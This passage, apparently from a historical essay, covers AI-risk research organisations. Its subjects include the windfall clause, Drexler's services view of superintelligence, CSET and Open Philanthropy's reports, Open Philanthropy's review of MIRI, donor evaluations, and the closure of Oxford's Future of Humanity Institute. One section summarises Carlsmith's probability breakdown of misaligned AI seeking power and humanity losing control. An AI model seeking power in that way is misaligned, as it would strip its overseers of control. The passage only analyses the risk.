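| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would pay just under 10% of its profits. For a company signing in 2019, the expected cost would have been much lower, because it would probably never have to pay and any payment would be decades away. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of such profits, continuing forever, and put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars. They compared this with the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. Their stated discount rate of about 10% a year gives a figure nearer $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

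The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to share options, which courts judge by what the directors could expect when they granted them. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

One objection to the clause is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that this might be better, but argued that a national tax would mostly help one country, while money from the clause could go to people anywhere. The clause also needs only a company's consent, not a political majority. They were less confident about evasion, since a company might hide its profits through accounting or refuse to pay. A company rich enough to owe hundreds of billions of dollars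 would also be hard to compel.

*Democratising AI* (2023) lists the clause as a "middle-ground" way to share the profits of AI. The clause has had little practical success, and no leading AI company is publicly known to have signed one. The nearest equivalent was at OpenAI, which in 2019 capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

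A company could reach the lowest band that requires payment without any breakthrough in AI. The oil company Saudi Aramco earned about $161 billion in 2022, or roughly 0.16% of gross world product, and would have owed about $0.6 billion under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small early payments of this kind, partly to test whether the system worked.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

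Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s, worked at the Oxford institute during these years. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he questioned the picture of advanced AI in Bostrom's book as a single agent with its own goals. Drexler thought people would be more likely to build many systems that each provided a service, such as translating a text, designing a part or checking a plan. Each system would do a limited task and then stop. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services.

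On this view, an intelligence explosion could come from AI automating AI research one task after another, with many people and programs involved, without any machine having to rewrite itself. Drexler also separated training from use. A system that developers improve in the laboratory need not keep learning, or have learning as a goal, while it works for a customer. People could have several different systems criticise one another's proposals and still make the final decision themselves.

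Drexler's proposal expanded Karnofsky's idea of tool AI into an economy of tools. It shares the weakness that customers may prefer a system that acts without waiting for them. Drexler claimed that people could get most of the benefits without agents, but he did not claim that agents were impossible.

Sandberg thinks Drexler's work "prefigured many of the later developments", which is partly right. Companies sell AI as a service, mostly train a model before customers use it, and often combine it with other programs. But Drexler expected general ability to come mainly from many specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and give advice, and companies increasingly sell it as an agent.

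### A research centre in Washington

The Oxford researchers mostly wrote for one another, for AI companies and for donors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in Washington in January 2019 to serve American officials. Open Philanthropy provided $55 million. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, which funds advanced research for American intelligence services.

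CSET's staff included data scientists and translators as well as policy analysts. They collected large numbers of research papers, patents, job advertisements and investment records, and translated Chinese policy documents that few officials could read. Analysts used this material to answer narrow questions. In 2019, for instance, they studied the careers of people with AI doctorates from American universities and found that more than 80% of the foreign graduates stayed in the country, a finding directly relevant to immigration policy. Other analysts studied the supply chain for advanced chips, which is relevant to later export controls.

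A busy official can use a short report with a number in it much more easily than an agenda with hundreds of questions. Outsiders can also, in principle, check the data. But counts of papers and patents don't cover secret military work or research that companies keep private. The results also depend on definitions, as Dewey Murdick, one of CSET's leaders, found when comparing countries' AI research.

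Working closely with one government also affects which questions a group studies. CSET mostly studied existing and imminent AI and its effects on American security. Officials have little use for a paper on how humanity should share the profits of AI in 2060. GovAI could work on that question, but officials were less likely to read its answer.

### Research inside a funder

Some of Open Philanthropy's staff wrote long reports to help it decide how much to spend on AI risk. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. She used the human brain and biological evolution as guides to how much computation the training might take, then projected the falling price of computation, better algorithms and rising budgets. Her median date was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

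Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

1. By 2070, people can build AI that plans well and has powerful abilities, at a reasonable cost: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
3. Building an aligned version is much harder than building a misaligned one that still seems worth using: 40%.
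4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. A critic can change one figure to see how much it affects the result. For example, doubling the third to 80% doubles the result. But small errors compound across the steps, so a slightly low figure at each one makes the result much too low. Carlsmith published other people's reviews of his report, and the reviewers' own estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. He later raised his own estimate to over 10%.

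Tom Davidson wrote two reports in 2021. In one he estimated the chance of AGI from how long researchers had been trying to build it, ignoring the details of AI. He treated each year of research since 1956 as an attempt that might have succeeded, and arrived at about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. In the other he asked whether AI could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%, so that the economy doubled in under three years instead of every 23. He thought this was plausible because, if machines could replace researchers, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and so more output.

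A funder can give an analyst a year or more to study a question even if no academic journal would publish the answer. It can also pay outside experts to review the work and act directly on the results. But researchers who depend on Open Philanthropy's grants have a reason to soften their criticism of its assumptions, so the funder may hear its own views repeated as if they were independent.

### Research inside AI companies

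OpenAI built a policy team under Jack Clark, a former journalist who later co-founded Anthropic. Miles Brundage moved there from Oxford in 2018. The published windfall clause paper gives an OpenAI email address for its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe. At DeepMind, Dafoe led what GovAI calls the Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team.

People in these jobs can study a model and argue for changes before its release. They also learn how a company actually makes decisions, which outsiders mostly have to guess. But the employer decides what they may publish and can ignore their advice. Brundage said he left OpenAI in 2024 partly because the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important.

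| | Main questions | Methods | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | How states, companies and the public should handle advanced AI | Political science, law, history, surveys | Researchers, AI companies, donors and, increasingly, officials |
| CSET | How AI affects American security and competition with China | Large datasets, translation, short policy reports | American officials and legislators |
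| Open Philanthropy's researchers | When advanced AI will arrive, and how dangerous it will be | Long reports with explicit probabilities and models | Its own grant-makers, then the wider field |
| Company policy teams | How to release and govern the company's own systems | Tests of unreleased models, policy research, internal advice | Company leaders, then regulators and the public |

The groups in the table had ties to one another. When GovAI relaunched in 2021, its five-member advisory board included Cotra from Open Philanthropy, Helen Toner from CSET and Dafoe from DeepMind.

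## 2016–2021: how funders and donors compared the organisations

By 2016, a donor worried about advanced AI could choose among about ten organisations. The few people who could follow the research closely often worked for one of these organisations or advised its funders. Over the next five years, Open Philanthropy, the pseudonymous donor Larks and the researcher Nuño Sempere each tried to assess what the organisations were achieving with their funding.

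### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Karnofsky had refused to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy and had to decide how much to give the same organisation, which had been renamed MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. All five came from MIRI's "Agent Foundations" agenda, which studies how an idealised mind should reason. MIRI thought people needed to understand this before they could build a very capable machine safely.

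Four of the five papers dealt with logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so any provable mathematical statement gets a probability of 1. But a real reasoner has limited time, and if nobody has computed some distant digit of π, it is sensible to give a one in ten probability that the digit is a 5, even though the answer is fixed. The fifth paper was about programs that reason about programs like themselves, which is difficult because a formal system can't, in general, prove its own reliability.

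Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) reviewed each of the four written papers. Eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, also reviewed these papers. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

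Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-reference, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

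They also doubted that the research was relevant, and strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That period runs to 2036, but every leading system since the review has come from deep learning, so they had good reason for doubt.

At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI had favoured work by newer staff, to show what the next person it hired might contribute. Larks thought this was a mistake because productive new employees can hide a decline among the founders, much as a company can buy a fast-growing business to distract investors from its failing core.

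Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. Its staff thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose an amount that would accurately signal their attitude.

Much of Open Philanthropy's case for giving anything had little to do with the five results, so the grant is a poor measure of what it thought of the research. MIRI had written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when few others did, and had helped other researchers and organisations get started. Its pessimism also added variety to the field. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more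 dismissive of AI risk.

### MIRI's reply and a larger grant

Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 95% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the probability of progress only from 50% to about 46% (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95)). But on this view, good reviews were unlikely even if MIRI had made progress, so donors would have had to rely on MIRI's own opinion of its work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem and said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

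MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and called most of the criticisms reasonable, or at least too complicated to settle quickly. Its executive director, Nate Soares, answered them individually in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). One outside reviewer, who admitted not having read the papers carefully, had called MIRI's researchers "smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit established methods, because other researchers were likely to neglect them.

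He agreed that two of the papers on logical uncertainty were not compelling on their own. One showed how to make probabilities respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims that cannot both be true add up to no more than 1. The other showed how to learn patterns, such as the apparently even spread of digits in π. The simplest methods for the two tasks conflicted, and trying to reconcile them led to the confidential fifth result, logical induction.

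Logical induction treats the probability of each mathematical statement as its price in an imaginary market. No trader with an efficient strategy should be able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. MIRI showed that a reasoner who meets this one condition also has many desirable properties.

Soares thought most of the remaining disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers was about two questions. He thought that aligning a very capable system without a deep theoretical understanding of how it reasons would be harder than they expected. He was also more optimistic than they were that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. Neither question could be settled by checking a proof, so better reviews of the mathematics would not have ended the disagreement.

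Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but in 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the first grant and would cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy said that a machine-learning researcher whom others regarded as outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction, and that it had previously found nobody of that standing who was so enthusiastic. It had also made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

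A single enthusiast is weak evidence, since a funder who asks enough people will probably find somebody who likes an unusual idea. But the balance of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it claimed only that there was now a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Such a chance can justify a grant from a funder that expects many of its grants to achieve little. One reader of the 2016 review lost a $1,000 even-odds bet with Carl Shulman that the next review would not rate MIRI's research more highly.

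### Larks reads the literature

Open Philanthropy had spent months on one organisation without comparing it with any other. Larks, who worked in institutional investment, tried to cover the whole field in an annual "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", which he published from 2016 to 2021. He compared his role to an investment analyst's. Sotala had compared two organisations in a similar way in 2011, but he mostly counted papers, while Larks read and judged them.

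Each year he looked through the organisations' publications, summarised those he thought most relevant and compared them with each organisation's spending. He gave extra credit for papers that nobody outside the field would have written. He also compared each organisation's financial reserves with its next year's budget, because an organisation with enough money for two years needs a donation less urgently.

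When a paper came from several organisations, Larks listed it under the first author's organisation. If an author had more than one affiliation, Larks credited an organisation concerned with existential risk rather than a university. These rules can give odd results when people change organisations. In the 2020 review, for example, Larks credited *The Windfall Clause* to the Future of Humanity Institute, although the paper lists an OpenAI address for its first author, O'Keefe.

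The table shows six of the organisations in the 2020 review. Larks gave the spending and reserves. The number of works is a count of the publications he summarised under each name. The cost per work, which he did not calculate, is spending divided by the number of works.

| Organisation | Works summarised | Spending in 2020 | Cost per work | Reserves, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 23 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Not disclosed |
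| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 10 | £854,000 (2019–20) | £85,400 | Not given |
| AI Impacts | 6 | $300,000 | $50,000 | 0.95 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 4 | $300,000 | $75,000 | 1.5 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 3 | $1.1 million | $367,000 | 0.6 |
| MIRI | 3 | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | 2.1 |

Taken literally, MIRI's work cost 50 times as much as that of AI Impacts. But MIRI kept most of its research secret by then, and the three works were forum posts Larks happened to find insightful. A "work" could also be anything from a blog post to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Larks acknowledged that donors who trust secret research can fall for charlatans, while refusing to fund it gives researchers a reason to publish dangerous ideas. He decided he couldn't keep supporting a large organisation for many years without tangible evidence. That December MIRI announced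 that its main line of research since 2017 was not making much progress.

The comparison was more informative about small organisations. In one annual review, Larks praised the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's productivity as "especially noteworthy" on a budget roughly a tenth of others'. In the same passage, he admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and weighed output against money subjectively.

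Citation counts gave some support to his view of the institute. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel built the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a collection of research on the safety of transformative AI. By their count, the Future of Humanity Institute had by far the most citations for non-technical work from 2016 to 2020, followed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. However, according to a reply in the discussion of the database, it covers small safety organisations especially well because they tend to answer emails, while researchers who don't belong to one are hard to track.

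Larks also noted that in December 2016, four years after its founding, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had no research on its website, though it told him that several pieces were in peer review. He harshly criticised the relevance of its work for several years, then wrote in 2020 that its productivity and focus had improved significantly. He also looked at funders, including Open Philanthropy, which paid for the doctorates of promising AI students. More than half of its 2018 group seemed to have published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020. Open Philanthropy told him the fellowships were partly meant to build a community.

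Larks didn't value most strategic research very highly, which is a serious drawback for anyone using his reviews to compare strategic research groups. He thought progress came mainly from solving technical problems, which also attracted good people to the field. A lot of strategic writing seemed to him to add little, and he thought campaigning to the public for regulation probably did harm by turning AI researchers against safety. Others shared some of his doubts. A commenter on *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review* wrote that most strategic papers are unenlightening, although a few early ones by Bostrom and Yudkowsky were extremely useful. A donor who disagreed with Larks about this could still use his summaries but would have reason to distrust his conclusions.

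He encouraged such disagreement by publishing his donation plans each year in a simple cipher, so that readers could make up their minds before decoding them. In 2016 he favoured MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, with a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. In 2020 his main choices were a technical research centre at Berkeley and a fund that gave small grants, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute no longer seemed to need the money.

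In his 2020 review, Larks also wrote that the field produced a considerable amount of poor work, and that researchers wasted time because nobody would say which work was poor. He said he would mostly keep quiet too, because he disliked conflict. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether he had omitted a paper because he hadn't read it or because he thought it was bad.

### Sempere tries to put numbers on impact

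In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Sempere tested whether evaluators could numerically estimate the impact of organisations guided by longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do today. He left out most organisations that Larks had covered, but made exceptions for several of the strategic research groups.

For each organisation, he listed the questions he would need to answer to make an estimate, then answered as many as he could. He hoped that even very uncertain estimates might be useful. If one organisation produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of value for a given cost, and another produces between 0.01 and 1,000, a donor should usually prefer the first even though the ranges overlap.

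Sempere also needed a common unit. One candidate was the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal long-term future. He produced no ranking because he could not convert a congressional hearing or a philosophy paper into microtopias, and because too many of his questions remained unanswered.

One evaluation shows how sensitive the estimates were to their assumptions. A group that researches ways to feed people after a nuclear war had a model of its own cost-effectiveness, which gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar would do more good in the group's work than in work on AI risk. When Sempere put his own assumptions into a version of the model, the figure fell to about 50%. The exercise usefully showed which assumptions mattered, but neither figure would have been a safe basis for a ranking.

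His conclusions about the strategic groups were mostly impressions:

- **CSET.** He read its testimony to Congress and found it thoughtful, but couldn't tell whether it had changed any policy. He expected its work to be valuable largely because Open Philanthropy had added $8 million to its original grant in early 2021.
- **The Future of Humanity Institute.** It was too large for a quick evaluation and published no annual review, so he relied mainly on its status, which he called a "lagging indicator" of impact.
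- **GovAI.** He thought it was doing particularly valuable work, and praised it for explaining clearly how its research was supposed to lead to results.
- **The Center on Long-Term Risk.** He was not enthusiastic about its research agenda but found it unusually open about its budget.
- **The Future of Life Institute.** Its video about swarms of killer drones had a million views. According to Seth Baum, though, it had annoyed important people in international security and made them harder to reach.

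Sempere was hardest on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He skimmed its researchers' past work and counted about five who were "aligned", four he was unsure about, and 14 who were "unaligned or unproductive". By "aligned" he meant roughly that they worked on things he considered valuable. He reported that people who read his draft called this "almost unfairly subjective". The 14 could include both a productive historian of pandemics and an AI specialist who produced little, so the count combines two different complaints.

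Sempere warned readers not to use the evaluations for real decisions as they stood. He had found significant errors in his own earlier work, including in at least three of ten evaluations of prize-winning essays. He also pointed out that longtermists look for opportunities in areas where results are hard to measure, because other donors neglect those areas, and that this makes it harder to tell whether the money did any good.

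### Could anyone rate these organisations?

GiveWell publishes recommendations for donors who want to save lives in poor countries, and Animal Charity Evaluators does the same for donors who want to help animals. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee (2023) asked why donors concerned with the long-term future had no equivalent and had to rely on funds that said "just trust us".

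Some replies said the task was impossible. Stuart Buck made the usual objection that there is no second Earth for comparison, and thought people could justify any grant by claiming everyone might die and then adjusting the probabilities. The commenter CEvans thought evaluators could do no better than judge an organisation's track record and the quality of its reasoning, which grant-makers already did.

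Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, thought this went too far. He can test whether his team recognises a known virus in a sample, even though he can't observe a prevented extinction. CEvans answered that such tests don't show how much a better method reduces the risk of extinction, and that strategic work on AI rarely allows such clear tests.

Thomas Larsen, who helped allocate grants at a longtermist fund, thought rough estimates were better than none. He measured impact in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe. He guessed that a campaign for a law on training powerful AI had a 4% chance of success and that the law, if passed, would cut the risk by one percentage point. By this estimate, the campaign was worth 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

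Larsen estimated that a year's work by an average new safety researcher was worth about 1.7 microdooms (0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000). Larsen assumed that 3,000 person-years of research had solved 1% of the alignment problem and that a full solution was half of what humanity needed. On these guesses, the campaign was worth about 240 years of research.

Larsen called both estimates terrible and said that a bad law might increase the risk by five percentage points, which would make the campaign worth minus 2,000 microdooms. The estimate helps to show that the decision depends on whether the law would be good, but it doesn't answer that question. A donor who saw only the figure of 400 could easily be misled.

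Eevee suggested avoiding the problem by rating organisations on things like research quality and workplace culture, and letting donors choose their own priorities. Jason, another commenter, doubted that many subfields agreed on what good research was. He also thought evaluators worked best when organisations had long records, stable programmes and room for more money. In his view, longtermist organisations often lacked these, and funders were likely to support the best fifth of them anyway.

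Many of the obstacles to evaluation were practical. Ozzie Gooen, who had commented on Sempere's draft, said that a few funders supplied most of the money and few people with the right skills wanted the job. He also thought there was a "gap of candid evaluation", because people in the field were on friendly terms. Larks said that his reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that he had never known how many people they helped, though some donors thanked him, occasionally years later.

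Nobody has a good answer to Buck's point about measuring the final result. But an evaluator can check whether an organisation publishes anything, what it costs, whether experts find mistakes in its work and whether its forecasts come true. Larks, working alone and unpaid, showed that outsiders could do part of this.

### Reviewers, funders and friends

The assessors also relied on one another's work, and some had ties to the organisations being compared. Sempere relied on Open Philanthropy's judgment of CSET, and on Larks's reviews for much of the research at the Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI. Larks used Riedel's citation counts and thanked Riedel for extensive comments on his draft. Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI, and his wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy. Christiano, one of the advisers who assessed MIRI, had collaborated with it, and Dewey had worked at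 the Future of Humanity Institute. Larks found the disclosures attached to the 2016 review painful to read, because he thought analysts shouldn't share a house with the people they assessed or date coworkers.

These people were mostly open about their connections, and in a field this small it would have been hard to find knowledgeable reviewers without any. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy listed shared values, particularly on effective altruism, as a point in MIRI's favour. Shared values may be a reasonable basis for choosing whom to fund, but they don't show that the research is good.

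Shared assumptions also reduce the value of a second opinion. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r, their average judgement is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers. Twelve reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and to nearly six if it is 0.1.

Open Philanthropy's eight outside academics were the best protection against this problem in any of the three assessments, but it recruited them to help judge MIRI's technical progress. Its own staff and advisers, who were already concerned about the risk from AI, judged whether the research would reduce that risk.

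In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised research on existential risk more broadly. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built the field on what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, longtermism and the view that a better world is one with more total well-being. They thought researchers should study how humanity might go extinct separately from which future would be best, and should give the public more say over which risks to accept. They also reported that some colleagues had advised them not to publish, for fear of losing funding.

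One reply is that people can want to prevent extinction without accepting these philosophies, since it would kill everyone now alive. Ord had made a similar case in *The Precipice*, drawing on several moral traditions. Cremer and Kemp also worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes they were criticising, so the field did employ dissenters. But this doesn't answer their point about money, because a researcher with a university post risks less by annoying a funder than one whose salary depends on the next grant.

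Sempere's evaluation of the Cambridge centre gives some support to Cremer and Kemp's concern. He marked the centre down for having researchers who did not share his priorities, while Cremer and Kemp would consider a variety of outlooks a strength. A funder who followed his method would gradually make the field more uniform, so agreement among its members would be weaker evidence that they were right.

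In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the AI safety community sustains itself, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that the same overlapping groups recruit newcomers, produce the community's claims and reward its work, and that anyone assessing those claims needs to understand this culture.

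However, most new subjects begin with a small group of people who fund, teach and cite one another, and that does not make their claims false. Concern about advanced AI has also spread well beyond the original community, as the range of experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows. But their agreement that serious risks exist is little evidence of whether a particular institute spent its money well, and most published opinions on that question still came from inside the community.

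A later study of co-authorship, *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), found a similar division in technical research. It covered 6,442 papers from 12 major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Strategic research groups mostly publish reports, not conference papers, so the study provides little direct evidence about them. It does suggest that safety researchers who seek a second opinion from a co-author usually get it from someone else in safety.

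## 2020–2024: the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Larks wrote in 2020 that the Future of Humanity Institute no longer seemed to need donations, and he had good reason. Open Philanthropy had given it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about ten times what the Martin School had provided over the institute's first seven years, and was the largest donation that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had yet received. But according to Sandberg, the institute never managed to spend much of that grant. The university closed the institute in 2024.

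### From 40 staff to none

The institute was at its largest just before the pandemic, with about 40 staff as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. In 2018 it had started scholarships for doctoral students at Oxford and a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to work on whatever seemed important.

In 2019, some staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document, which remained private, and voted on them, according to one participant's recollection reported in Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. Somebody also warned that too much of the institute's research stayed in private documents and so had little effect. That suggestion got ten votes, compared with 15 for the most popular one.

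In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, though it sometimes agreed to exceptions on hiring. GovAI, the institute's largest team, left in 2021, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the scholars programme, resigned that August. By June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level. That year the institute also lost the ability to update its website.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and wrote out a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

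Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

To resolve the institute's difficulties, its senior staff had considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university altogether. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Some suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, but nobody has published evidence of it.

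### Why it closed

The people who worked there mostly blame bureaucracy. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation", and his best-known example is a small grant that took 308 emails to get into an account the institute could use, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes a more serious case. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the project didn't expand.

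Bostrom gave the same explanation in a statement to the Guardian, quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, where he described "a pressure to conform" and "a death by bureaucracy". The institute's closing notice, written by Toby Ord and quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, also mentions administrative headwinds. The three accounts are not independent, because Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord all worked at the institute and had reason to see its end in the same way.

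Sandberg is more convincing where he criticises his own side. He writes that the institute didn't invest enough in university politics and made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. The institute began informally and needed more internal structure as it grew, a change he thinks it "somewhat failed" to make.

Ough found other insiders who agreed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute who went on to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt, in a resignation letter that Ough read, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom says it set the institute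 back administratively by about a year. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, thought Bostrom's stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but harmful in the head of an institute that had to survive university politics.

Many of the quarrels were petty. The university told staff off for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. Once, the institute bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty went on paying the monthly charge. A deeper problem, according to Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, was that philosophers at Oxford valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might improve the world. By the faculty's standard, the institute would have seemed large and demanding, with a modest output.

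Ough's reporting is the fullest outside account, but it too comes mainly from the institute's side. The chair of the faculty declined to comment, and Oxford answered a detailed list of questions with a short general statement. Asterisk, the magazine that published the article, discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor.

Oxford has said very little in public. It told Ough that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided, after such a review, to close the institute. In a second statement, available in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement gives a reason. The only specific reason comes second-hand from Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.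 Oxford has not contradicted him, and Sandberg also mentions the faculty's limited capacity for hiring. But it is still unclear why an institute with millions of pounds unspent could not have paid for more administrators.

Other people connected the closure with the scandals around Bostrom and his allies. Oxford's student newspaper ran the headline *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, although its article also reported the complaints about bureaucracy. The institute's links to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also embarrassed it. His plans for longtermist philanthropy had drawn some of its staff to the Bahamas in the summer of 2022. His business collapsed that autumn, and it emerged that he had defrauded his customers.

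The scandals were probably not the main reason for the closure, because the freeze began about two years before either of them. By the time they broke, the institute had lost GovAI and many of its researchers. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not affected the decision. This denial is weaker evidence than the dates, because a university might well say the same whether or not it was true.

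The email probably made a rescue harder. While Bostrom, the director, was suspended, the university forbade him to do the institute's business. It also refused to discuss the institute's future with his staff, because that was a matter for the director. The institute lost about seven months this way, shortly before its contracts came up for renewal.

In a eulogy he gave at a pub, Ord called the institute's closure "overdetermined". The evidence supports him on the main point, that relations with the faculty had broken down well before 2023 and that the institute was partly responsible. It is harder to say whether the faculty was trying to close the institute or only to control it. Every former member of staff Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to stifle their work, but they were inferring a motive, and the faculty has not published its side.

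### What the institute's design cost

Sandberg credits several unusual choices for the institute's success. The first was to offer contracts of only two or three years. Dismissing anyone was nearly impossible at Oxford, so short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unproven people. Sandberg guesses that about 30% received an offer to stay on. He thinks the arrangement also put off careerists and attracted people who loved the work.

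Two-year contracts would also have put off people with children or permanent posts elsewhere, including experienced professors who might have helped the institute deal with the faculty.

Short contracts also made a hiring freeze far more damaging, because staff numbers fell much faster than they would have at an organisation with permanent staff. Suppose that 40 people hold three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, that 30% of them stay on when their contracts end, and that nobody new can join. After two years, about 27 contracts have ended and only eight of those people remain, leaving a staff of 21. After three years, the staff is down to 12. The faculty could shrink the institute without dismissing anybody, and eventually closed it by letting the last contracts run out.

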